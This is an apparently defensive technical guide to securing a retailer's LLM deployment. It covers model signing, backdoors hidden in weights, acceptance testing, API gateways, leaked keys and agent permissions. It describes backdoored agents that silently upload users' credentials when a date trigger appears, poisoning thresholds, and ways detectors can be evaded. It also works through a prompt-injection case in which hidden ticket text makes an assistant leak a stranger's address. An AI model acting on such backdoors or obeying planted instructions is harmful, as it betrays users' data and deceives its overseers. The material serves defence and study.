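NVIDIA is the clearest success. According to CoSAI, every NVIDIA model published in the company's NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature.

The figures for Hugging Face are much less encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. These were signatures on entries in a repository's history, not OMS signatures on a finished model. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) adds that Hugging Face did not expose its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display of whether a signature was valid, which can't be trusted if the site is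 compromised. The 2023 count predates OMS, and the share of signed models could be much higher now.

A signature protects a model file only if someone checks it. By default, KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models, does not verify the models it downloads from hubs and storage services. Kliukovkin's proposal to add checks was still under review in July 2026. Red Hat ships an add-on that verifies OMS signatures, but only for deployments that an operator marks. Sigstore designed its signing library so that hubs such as Hugging Face and frameworks such as PyTorch could build it in, but Kliukovkin says checking signatures at download is still manual.

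The retailer should therefore expect to find many models unsigned and to set up its own checks. For an unsigned model, it can record the files' hashes when it first downloads them, ask the publisher to confirm the hashes through a separate channel, and sign the files with its own key. Without that confirmation, it will detect only changes made after the download.

### When somebody changes the model

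Fine-tuning a model changes its weights, and so does quantising it, which compresses the model by storing its weights with fewer bits. The original signature then no longer matches, so whoever makes the change has to sign the new files. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods have to process the entire model again even after a small update.

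Deskhand has been through both changes. If the start-up signs only the final file, the retailer knows who released it but has no proof that it came from the model the start-up described. For a full chain, Alibaba would need to sign a statement for the base model, and the start-up would need to sign one for each change. Each statement would list the hashes of the input and output files.

The retailer could in principle check the compression by repeating it and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders can do this for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 had usable files. They calculated

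verifiable share = files with enough recorded information to rebuild exactly ÷ files examined

The result was 0 out of 198. The original weights and any calibration data were obtainable for up to 148, but no repository fully recorded how the publisher had built the compression program, and GGUF has no field for this information. Nineteen model pages gave the program's version, but none stated the compiler, the processor type or the relevant arithmetic setting.

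That doesn't mean nobody can rebuild the files. Liu and Tsai took four well-documented repositories and tried to reproduce two compressed files from each. Using only the information on the model pages, they matched one of the eight. They matched seven on an ordinary PC processor after working out two missing details:

- how many bits the publisher had used for each part of the model
- whether the compiler had combined multiplications and additions into single operations, which changes the rounding

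A mismatch is weak evidence of tampering, because two honest people can compress the same weights and get different files. But accepting a near match isn't safe either. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed among these differences, and a carefully targeted change could evade their statistical test altogether.

Publishers could fix much of this easily. One compiler setting made the results identical across the two kinds of computer in the main comparison, with no measurable loss of quality. Publishers would also need to release the exact calibration file, because when Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text, 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights came out different.

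It would be easier for the retailer to download the start-up's signed full-size weights, compress them itself and sign the result with its own key. It then doesn't have to trust anyone else's compression. An engineer would need some time to do this and to repeat the behavioural tests on the new file. Those tests matter because an attacker can design full-size weights that turn harmful only after compression, even if the compression is done honestly and fully signed.

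## Testing for harmful behaviour hidden in the weights

Even if Deskhand's files pass every scan and carry a valid signature, the model could still have a backdoor that activates when its trigger appears. A backdoor learned in training consists of the same kind of numbers that let the model answer questions about deliveries, so it contains no code for a malware scanner to find.

In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), researchers retrained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion weights to work as agents that run commands. The agents did what users asked when the system prompt gave a year before 2026. If it gave 2026, they also uploaded the user's credentials to an attacker in at least 99.6% of requests. With the models' randomness turned off, the agents' replies never mentioned the upload. A poisoned chat template can have a similar effect, but a reviewer can read a template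 to see what it does, which isn't possible with weights.

### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

A model's publisher controls its training data, while an outsider can only put documents on the web and hope that a developer collects them for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using poisoned documents to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies assumed that an outsider had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would protect large models because they train on more text.

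Teaching a model to output gibberish is easier than teaching an agent to download and run an attacker's script. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attempted the latter in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, and 250 poisoned documents never worked. Poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents, made the 4-billion-weight model produce the attacker's command in about half of all single tries, and at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts. Later training on clean data barely reduced this. The trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which a user could easily type without the attacker's help. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead, the attack worked on only 10.5% of prompts.

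The number 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour. The broader finding that the count matters more than the percentage has held up better. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 versions of their 4-billion-weight agent. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however little clean data they used, but it often did with about 1,000 or more. Other backdoors need far fewer. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) needed about 23 examples to reliably backdoor an adapter, a small add-on to a model, when the model had 1.5 billion weights, and 15 or fewer when it had 7 billion. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where input length is the trigger, 90 examples gave an average success rate of 91%.

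A dishonest publisher could reach any of these numbers, because an LLM can generate thousands of examples. It would be harder for an outsider posting comments on web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that each comment has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, placing 250 documents would take comments on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting, but placing 500,000 would take about 385 million pages. The retailer should therefore worry more about the start-up, or someone who has broken into it, than about strangers posting comments.

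### Recovering the trigger from the model

Guessing a trigger is hopeless without some clue. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the fragments it reads, has about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by using the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

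1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It finds the strings that recur in this output.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts. A string is more suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, if the output becomes unusually predictable, and if the normal answer becomes unlikely.
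4. It tests the ten most suspicious strings and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, it detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code.

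The claim that the method needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour is only partly true. For the insecure-code backdoors, the last step used a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in code. A tester would need a different measure to notice that a support assistant had started giving bad refund advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers, and that they mostly tested fixed phrases. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*) found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model.

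Simpler searches do worse. For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt until the model misbehaves found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Trying a list of about 24,000 tokens one by one ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 test settings, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. The result shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody has guessed it.

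### Inspecting activations and comparing weights

Activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while it processes text, can reveal a backdoor clearly if the tester already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used known triggers to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. An acceptance tester doesn't know the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues (not the DITTO team) tried to work out a trigger's meaning from activations when they knew only the harmful behaviour. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed on more realistic ones.

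Haselhorst and colleagues need neither the trigger nor the behaviour. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. They then run both models on new prompts and calculate

suspicion score = sum over all layers of the distance between the two models' activations

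Prompts related to the trigger tend to score highest, even if none contains it. For eight backdoored models, mostly with 7 billion weights, the quality of the top-ten list ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect and a random order gets about 0.02. The list is useful to investigators, but these scores aren't detection rates, because someone still has to read the list and decide whether anything is wrong. The researchers also included a few groups of test prompts they had chosen for their closeness to triggers.

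A tester can also compare a retrained model's weights with those of its base model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token. Much of this pattern comes from the base model, so the method compares the suspect with at least five clean models retrained from the same base:

token's score = (effect in the suspect − mean effect in the clean models) ÷ standard deviation in the clean models

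The highest-scoring token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with roughly 360 million weights each. In a separate test of whether a model had a backdoor at all, the method flagged two of six clean models, but none after a correction for differences in training.

Deskhand is more than 20 times larger than those models, and size can affect detection. Khilar cites an earlier weight-based detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion (0.5 is no better than chance). An attacker who knows Khilar's method can also evade it. When Khilar penalised high trigger scores during training, detection fell to zero while the backdoor still worked every time. If the backdoor was already in Alibaba's base model, subtracting the base would hide it.

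Better tests may still miss some backdoors. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who constructs the weights of certain networks simpler than LLMs can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of those weights will find. The proofs don't cover backdoors that a model learns from poisoned data, and those may be easier to detect.

| Method | What the tester needs | Can a deployer use it on a hosted model? |
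|---|---|---|
| Trigger recovery (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model files, to read attention inside the model | No |
| Matched activations (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The weights, a clean public model and a short training run | No |
| Comparison with the base (Khilar) | Both sets of weights and at least five clean retrained models | No |
| Trying a list of tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | The model's answers and a behaviour to look for | Yes, but it takes millions of calls |

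Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) confirms that its scanner doesn't work on models available only through an API. For the hosted model, the retailer can run its own behavioural tests and ask the provider what it has tested. For Deskhand, the retailer should try Microsoft's method first, because the published tests include models of about the same size. A clean result would be mildly reassuring.

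### An acceptance test for a new or updated model

An acceptance test determines whether a particular version may go into service. The retailer should set the pass marks before seeing any results. It should test with the production system prompt, chat template and settings, but connect the tools to dummy data.

The fixed task set might contain 500 past customer questions, each with an acceptable answer and the correct tool request. It has to stay private because a developer could otherwise train a model on it. A good score is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained scored 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

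The security set contains attacks, such as instructions hidden in tickets and delivery notes, requests for another customer's address, and demands for refunds. It should also vary the features that researchers have used as triggers, including dates, file paths, rare characters and input length. Dates are especially easy to vary. If the system prompt includes the date, the retailer can repeat the tests with dates up to 16 May 2027, when Deskhand's approval ends, which would catch a model designed to misbehave from January.

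The test has to check every tool request as well as the reply, since the *SilentCall* agents didn't mention their uploads. Repeating some tests with the model's randomness turned up can also help. One of the 4-billion-weight agents made the malicious upload in 0.3% of untriggered requests with randomness off, and in about 1.3% with it set high. At the high setting, 1,000 ordinary requests would produce about 13 malicious uploads, any of which could reveal the backdoor to a tester who doesn't know the trigger. The retailer can turn up the randomness of a hosted model only if the provider lets customers change that setting.

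The retailer should then compare the new version with the previous one question by question, because the total scores could be equal even with 30 new failures and 30 new successes. In another case, the new version might fail 30 questions that the old one passed and pass 15 that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, each of these 45 changes would be as likely to be a failure as a success, and the typical gap between the two counts would be about √45, or 6.7. The gap of 15 is more than twice that, so the new version would probably be worse.

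An unexplained change in benchmark scores can also be a warning. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by up to 10%, while scores on other benchmarks hardly changed. They compared each backdoored model with a clean one retrained in the same way, which the retailer doesn't have. An ordinary update could also change the score, so a change is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering.

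Compressing a model can activate hidden behaviour, so the retailer has to rerun the whole test after quantising one. It also has to run a new test after retraining, because *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning itself activates the backdoor.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the retailer draws n requests at random from real traffic, and the model handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

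(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If all 3,000 tests pass, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, all 3,000 tests would pass less than 5% of the time. At 2,000 conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% would still produce about two failures a day. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

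The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the checker detects every failure. Rewording 100 old tickets 30 times each doesn't give 3,000 independent tests. The attacks the security team wrote aren't a random sample, so the bound doesn't apply to the security set.

By the same reasoning, little is known about how often backdoor detectors raise false alarms. The Microsoft test had none on 13 clean models, but even if those models were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate of up to 21%. For the six clean models in Khilar's test, the limit is 39%. Both limits use the exact formula because 3/n is too rough for such small samples.

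A backdoor breaks the link between the test and later use. If t is the share of requests that contain the trigger, then

failure rate = t × (failure rate with the trigger) + (1 − t) × (failure rate without it)

If no test request contains the trigger, t is zero and the first term is also zero. The test then measures only the failure rate without the trigger, however many requests the retailer sends.

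One version of the *SilentCall* agent made no malicious uploads in 1,000 untriggered requests, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate for such requests. With the year changed to 2026, it made malicious uploads on 99.7% of the same requests. The bound was correct for requests dated before 2026, but on 1 January 2026 the share of requests containing the trigger, t, would have gone from 0 to 1.

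Running more tests helps only if the trigger sometimes appears in the traffic from which the tests are sampled. If it appears in one request in 100,000, then 3,000 random tests have about a 3% chance of including it, and the retailer would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. An attacker who knows the trigger can send it, however rare it is in normal traffic. The retailer then has to rely on limits outside the model, such as Deskhand having no access to the refund tool.

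## Controlling which people and applications may use a model

Outside the model, the first limits are on who can call it and what data they can send. Besides the support assistant, callers include engineers' coding tools and the marketing team's program for drafting product descriptions. If each of these has its own key for the provider, someone has to find and replace every copy when a key leaks.

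If every model call goes through one gateway, the retailer can set access rules, log calls and revoke access in one place. This works only if nobody can bypass the gateway, so the firewall should block other machines from reaching model providers, and the server that runs Deskhand should accept calls only from the gateway.

### What happens to a request at the gateway

When the support assistant sends a customer's question, the gateway goes through five steps:

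1. It authenticates the caller. The application presents a signed token, and the gateway checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token is meant for this gateway.
2. It looks up the caller's role and approved purpose in the rules from the governance service. It ignores any role or purpose stated in the request, because an attacker who controls the application could write anything there.
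3. It checks that the caller may use this model with this class of data, and that the call fits within the spending limit.
4. It removes the application's token and adds the provider's credential, which the application never sees.
5. It forwards the request, returns the answer, and records the caller, model, time and cost.

It should record refused requests too, since a run of refusals may be the first sign of a stolen token.

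The spending check is harder than it looks, because the gateway can't know in advance how long an answer will be. It can only calculate an upper limit:

maximum cost = input tokens × input price + output limit × output price

The gateway should reserve the maximum cost of each call before forwarding it, then correct the amount afterwards. If it counted only finished calls, an attacker could send 500 at once and all of them would pass the spending limit check. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the gateway should reserve 8.8 cents for a call with 6,000 input tokens and an output limit of 1,000.

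With 2,000 conversations a day and three calls in each, the retailer would spend at most $528, so a daily limit of $800 leaves room for a busy day. The retailer also needs a limit per customer, or one person could use up the daily limit and shut out everyone else.

### Roles, attributes and one policy

Under role-based access control, an administrator gives each caller a role that carries permissions. The role "customer-facing application" might permit use of the hosted model and Deskhand. Roles are easy to review because anyone can read the list and see who may use what. They become awkward when permission depends on more than who is calling. With four applications, three classes of data, and separate test and production systems, the retailer could need 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 roles, and an administrator in a hurry will probably pick the broadest one.

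Attribute-based access control applies rules to facts about the caller, the data, the model and the circumstances. One rule can replace many roles, and it can use facts that change by the minute, such as the money already spent. But finding out who can send customers' addresses to Deskhand means working through the rules instead of reading a list. The rules also work only if somebody has filled in the attributes. The gateway should refuse documents that nobody has classified, although this will frustrate users until somebody classifies them.

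The retailer can use a few roles for the broad divisions and attributes for the rest. Its policy for the support assistant might be:

```
model = the hosted model, approved version only
IF the gateway's own health check shows that the hosted model is down:
    model = Deskhand 8B, approved files only

ALLOW the call if ALL of these are true:
    caller's identity = support-assistant
    caller's role     = customer-facing application
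    caller's system   = production
    approved purpose  = answering customers
    data class        = public, or customer contact and order details
    today's date is no later than the expiry date of the model's approval
    spent today + maximum cost of this call <= daily limit
    spent on this customer today + maximum cost <= customer limit

OTHERWISE refuse the call and record which condition failed
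```

The data class comes from the approval record because a careless developer could mark addresses as public if the application labelled its own data. The gateway can also run a crude check of the text for data such as card numbers, which customers sometimes type into a chat without being asked.

This policy covers only the call to the model. The assistant's use of the order database and the refund system needs separate rules.

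### Short-lived tokens and long-lived keys

A long-lived key works until somebody cancels it. A short-lived token might work for 15 minutes, after which the application automatically fetches another. An attacker who finds an expired token in an old log or backup can't use it. Short lifetimes help less if the attacker controls the application's machine and can keep requesting new tokens.

The application also has to prove its identity to get a token, and doing so with a permanent password would bring back the original problem. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) recommends workload identity, in which each program gets verifiable proof of its identity and exchanges it for short-lived access. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, but this advice would reduce the need for them.

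A credential's scope is the set of things it can do. The assistant's token should work only at the gateway and only for its approved models. ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* shows the danger of a wide scope. By default, a new Google Cloud key opens every service enabled in its project, including the Gemini models. One Reddit user, whose normal monthly bill was about $180, reported that a thief ran up $82,314 in charges in two days in February 2026.

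That is one person's account, but the retailer could suffer the same kind of loss even with a gateway, because a thief with the provider's key can call the provider directly and bypass the gateway's spending limit. The retailer should also set a spending limit in its provider account, if the provider offers one.

Rotation means replacing a key regularly. The retailer creates a second key, switches the gateway to it, confirms that nothing still uses the first key, and then cancels it. GitGuardian explains that teams put off rotation because they have copied their keys into build systems, code and container images, and fear breaking something. Rotation is a small job if only the gateway uses the provider's key.

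API keys belong in a vault, a service that stores secrets and releases them only to named programs, and should never be in a prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the applications tested revealed system prompt content when attacked. Access secrets made up only 1.6% of what leaked, but one popular travel planner had a working key for a mapping service in its prompt. Staff can also expose a key by pasting it into a chatbot. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that this copies the key into systems designed to keep and retrieve text, so it is hard to know where the copies are.

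### How many keys leak

GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services on public GitHub in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. It scans newly published code for strings that look like keys. It counts keys in distinctive formats without testing them, but counts keys in formats prone to false matches only after finding them valid.

The total therefore includes some keys that no longer work. It also includes keys for search services and agent-building tools, which may not let a thief call a model. The growth rate is uncertain too, because GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services in 2025, and some of them identify keys that it previously classed as generic. But the count leaves out private code and apps on customers' phones.

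GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) were valid, which gives some idea of how many leaked keys work. Some of the others may have worked when they first leaked.

Leaked keys can keep working for years. Of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. This figure covers secrets of every kind, and the rate may be lower for AI keys because their owners notice large bills. Organisations with security expertise can leak credentials too. Krebs on Security reported in May 2026 that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had published credentials for several highly privileged cloud accounts on GitHub.

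### Where stolen access goes

Cohen and Fogel (2026), researchers at Pillar Security, set up a decoy that looked like an exposed AI server and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days. They linked some of the attacks to a marketplace that resold access to models. Wiz, a cloud security company, says the operation worked in three stages: automated scanners found open servers, a second stage tested what each could do, and the marketplace sold access at a discount. According to the security company Sysdig, the marketplace operated through Telegram and Discord and took PayPal and cryptocurrency.

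The 35,000 sessions were attacks on a decoy, and a single automated attacker can produce thousands, so the figure doesn't show how many companies had access stolen or how much of that access was sold. The choice of targets is more informative, because the attackers looked for self-hosted model servers with no authentication, which they could use without stealing a key. Deskhand's server would be an easy target if an engineer left it open to the internet.

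There is also a larger grey market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers by looking for their web addresses in code published with research papers, then searching GitHub for more code that used those addresses. It counted 187 papers that had used these services. The study doesn't establish where the resellers got their credentials, so it isn't evidence of theft.

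The researchers audited three resellers in detail, and 11 of the 24 model endpoints they tested failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services. An engineer who buys cheap access for the retailer could get an untested model and send customers' messages to a stranger.

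### Searching with the customer's rights

The support assistant adds passages from old tickets to the prompt. Since it serves every customer, its own account can read every ticket. If it searches with those rights, a customer who asks about a cracked table could get passages from somebody else's complaint, including a name and address. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program acts for someone but uses its own broader rights instead of theirs.

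Telling the model to keep other customers' details private isn't enough. Developers have reasons to keep system prompts private as well, and most of the applications in the prompt-leaking study revealed theirs. The application has to keep the passages away from the model in the first place:

1. It takes the customer's identity from the login, never from the conversation.
2. It sends that identity to the search service with the query.
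3. The search service excludes every document that the customer may not read, and only then ranks the rest.
4. The application adds the best passages to the prompt.

In the third step, the service should remove forbidden passages before it picks the ten best. If it picked first, a customer who may read 1% of the tickets would get only 0.1 permitted passages on average, assuming those tickets are no more likely to match than the others. The assistant would usually have no passages to answer from, and a developer might be tempted to loosen the filter.

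Filtering also limits prompt injection through support tickets, since a ticket with hidden instructions can reach only the attacker's own conversations. However, the assistant can no longer use staff's solution to one customer's problem to help another customer. Staff can get round this by writing up common solutions, without personal details, for every customer to read.

A search index often has its own copy of each document's permissions. If that copy updates only overnight, an employee who changes departments at noon can still find her old department's files that afternoon. The search service should therefore check the current permissions before it returns a passage. A cache of earlier answers needs the same check, or one customer could receive another's answer.

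These controls don't work for anything a model has learned in training. If the retailer retrains Deskhand on old tickets, the weights won't have separate permissions for each customer, and any user might be able to extract another customer's details. The retailer should remove personal details before training, or leave the tickets in the search index, where it can filter them.

### Who can read or change the weights

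Anyone can download the original Deskhand weights, so a thief gains little by copying the retailer's. Changing the retailer's copy is much more serious, because it gives the attacker control of every answer. Only the automated approval process should be able to write to the registry, and only after two people approve the change. The model servers need only read access. If the retailer retrains the model on private data, it must also restrict read access.

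NIST's (2026) draft outline of security controls is for predictive AI, which includes systems that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants, but its advice on access applies equally well to LLMs. NIST suggests separate identities for training systems, model servers and monitoring programs, with each account limited to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. At the retailer, the model server's account could then read Deskhand's files but not the tickets used for training, and the monitoring program wouldn't need access to the weights.

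NIST also includes a control against copying a model out of the organisation. An alarm may be too slow to stop this, because Deskhand's 8 billion weights take up about 4 GB at 4 bits each, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer that in 32 seconds. The model servers have no internet access, which is better protection. Backups and engineers' laptops also need attention, since the registry doesn't control copies stored there.

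### Conditions set by the provider

The provider of a hosted model sets its own rules about who may use it and for what. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and requires organisations to apply for Mythos. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), is that the ability to find and fix a vulnerability can also help someone exploit it.

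Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work:

| Level | Permitted work | Approved users | API keys in Anthropic's console |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit | Must expire within seven days; none from 15 December 2026 |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Up to 75 | None |
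| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Up to 25 | None |

The retailer's security team could apply for Defense Access to examine the company's own website, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The retailer couldn't use Mythos to run its support assistant, because approval covers only internal use by default and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Most participants must also let Anthropic retain their data, so the gateway should keep customer records out of these calls.

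The new terms ban API keys, so a gateway that stores one permanent key for each provider won't meet them. Anthropic recommends moving to workload identity. The gateway also needs a separate list of approved users for each level. At the two higher levels, every administrator counts towards the user limit, and exceeding it suspends access in every workspace.

An organisation needs someone to track these conditions because they change quickly. Anthropic expanded the programme on 6 October 2026, released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams through a government cloud on 30 November, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). The ban on keys for Defense Access follows two weeks later.

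Safeguards can also change which model answers. When the earlier Fable 5 came out in June, its safeguards redirected queries on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A deployer that had approved and tested only Fable 5 would then also have been using a second model. The gateway should record which model answered whenever the provider supplies the model's name.

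### The case against a single gateway

A gateway holds in one place what an attacker would otherwise have to collect from many applications, and its failure can stop every product that uses a model. Gateway software can also have security flaws. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) cites an April 2026 advisory about an SQL injection flaw in the LiteLLM code that checks callers' API keys. That code has to handle requests from callers it hasn't yet identified.

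*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the encrypted connection from the application ends at the gateway, which handles the request as plain text before sending it on. Encryption therefore doesn't stop someone who controls the gateway from copying secrets from the text or altering a tool request, for example to send a refund to another account.

The retailer can reduce the damage from a break-in at the gateway. If the gateway uses short-lived credentials, a stolen copy of its disk soon becomes useless, although an attacker inside the running gateway can still make calls. Using separate gateways and provider accounts for customer-facing products and staff tools would keep a break-in at one from exposing the other. The people who run a gateway shouldn't be able to change its policies alone or edit its log. Running several copies on different machines protects against hardware failure,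 but not against a bug or a bad policy that they all share.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes a stronger measure called AEGIS, which handles the plain text only inside an enclave, a protected part of the processor that the machine's operator can't look into. The enclave also proves to callers which code it is running. In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked all four attacks by a malicious gateway and added little overhead. AEGIS is designed to pass requests through unchanged, but the retailer's gateway also has to apply policies and count spending. Each function moved into the enclave adds code that could contain a flaw.

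Working without a gateway also has risks, because secrets are spread across many machines. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 computers infected by the Shai-Hulud 2 malware and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The retailer has several applications and two models, so it is probably better off with a gateway, provided that someone has time to maintain it. A company with one application and one provider might do better with a vault and the provider's spending limits, because it would have one less piece of software to patch.

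## Controlling what AI agents may do with tools and data

The gateway controls whether the support assistant may call a model. The model's reply may contain a request to look up an order or issue a refund, and some part of the system has to decide whether to carry it out. If the model makes that decision, anyone who can get text into the prompt can influence it.

### A poisoned ticket

Suppose customer 20417 opens a support ticket about a late lamp and adds a paragraph that looks like a note from staff. According to the note, this customer also manages order 58213, and the assistant should include that order's name and address in its next answer. The order belongs to a stranger. A week later, the customer asks in the chat where the lamp is. The search service returns the ticket, correctly, because it's the customer's own. The model then requests a tool:

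look_up_order(order = 58213)

The result depends on whose access rights the order service applies. If the assistant connects through an account that can read every order, the service returns the stranger's address and the model puts it in the reply. An instruction in the system prompt can't reliably prevent this.

If the application attaches the logged-in customer's number to every tool request, the order service can check it against the number of the customer who placed the order. Order 58213 belongs to customer 31990, so the service refuses a request for it that carries the number 20417. Nothing in the ticket can change either number. As with document searches, the application has to take the customer's number from the login rather than from the model, because an attacker could tell the model to write 31990.

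The same check of the user's rights gives much less protection when the assistant works for staff. Suppose a complaints handler, who may read every customer's ticket, asks an internal assistant to summarise one that contains hidden instructions. Those instructions could lead the assistant to email 50 customers' addresses to an outsider. The check would pass because she is allowed to read those records and send email, so the assistant needs narrower rights than hers.

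### What filters add

A filter scans incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an instruction to the assistant. It can stop attacks copied from the internet, and its alerts show the security team that someone is attempting an attack.

The 2026 tests by Fogel and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that filters are a weak last line of defence. One defence against hidden instructions had no measurable effect, and another stopped some attacks but left the agent unable to complete any legitimate task. The instructions arrived as system messages through a tampered chat template, so defences may work better against instructions hidden in a ticket.

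Even a good filter gives an attacker many chances. If it misses a share m of attacks and the attacker makes n independent attempts, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If the filter misses 5% of malicious tickets and an attacker sends 50, the chance that at least one gets through is 92%, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't. Fifty near-copies might all fail, while an attacker who learns from each failure might need only ten. Tightening the filter can also block honest customers. If it wrongly blocks 1% of the retailer's 2,000 daily conversations, 20 honest customers a day don't get an answer.

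The order service's comparison can fail too, for example if a programmer leaves it out of one part of the service. But testers can find that fault and programmers can fix it, and then rewording the ticket won't get around the comparison. Filters are still useful where permissions don't apply, such as when a ticket makes the assistant give bad advice without using any tool.

### Giving an agent part of a user's rights

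The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it a person's password or a permanent key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post based partly on public comments, warns that this makes it hard to establish who did what. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it. The retailer can then work out the agent's rights for each task:

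permitted actions = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be on all three lists. A customer may read her own orders and change her address. The assistant may read orders and issue refunds of up to €50. A question about a late lamp needs only her order, so that is all the assistant gets. The order service could receive a token with these contents:

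```
agent       = support-assistant
acting for  = customer 20417
valid at    = order service only
may do      = read this customer's orders
purpose     = delivery question, conversation 1042
expires     = 14:10 (issued at 14:00)
```

The complaints handler's token would name the customer whose ticket she opened, so the assistant couldn't collect the other 50 addresses. The application has to set the purpose from something the attacker doesn't control, such as which ticket she clicked. If the model could choose the purpose after reading the ticket, an attacker could use hidden text in the ticket to influence that choice.

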